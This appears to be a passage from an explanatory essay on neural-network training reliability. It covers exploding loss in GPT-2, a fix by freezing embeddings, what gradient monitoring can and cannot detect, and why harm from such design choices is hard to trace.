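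LeCun's point that engineering usually comes before theory applies to reliability too. Engineers test, monitor and back up many things they cannot derive from first principles. GPT-2 users could avoid the exploding loss without knowing why it happened by switching to ordinary attention or 32-bit numbers, although this was slower. Janati and colleagues also found a practical fix, which was to freeze a network's embeddings and final layer about 2,000 steps after it had learned the task. In five runs, accuracy on new pairs stayed above 95% at all 4,519 later checks.

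Testing works only if it measures the right thing. Monitoring the size of the gradient would have revealed the first failure that Chen and colleagues saw, but not the error that remained after the repair. Finding that error required a comparison with a slower, more accurate calculation, which a team could run periodically on a few batches with little extra computation. Training several copies is less useful when they share a fault. In the experiments by Janati and colleagues, all five seeds failed with the standard loss.

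All these failures happened in experiments and benchmarks, not in products. They show that design choices can make a network unreliable, but we can only guess how often this has harmed people who use AI systems. Tracing such harm to an optimiser or a type of normalisation would be difficult, because investigators would have to retrain the model with only that choice changed. Chen and colleagues point out that developers can easily blame a model's worse performance on its data or hyperparameters. Finding few cases would therefore be weak evidence that few had occurred.
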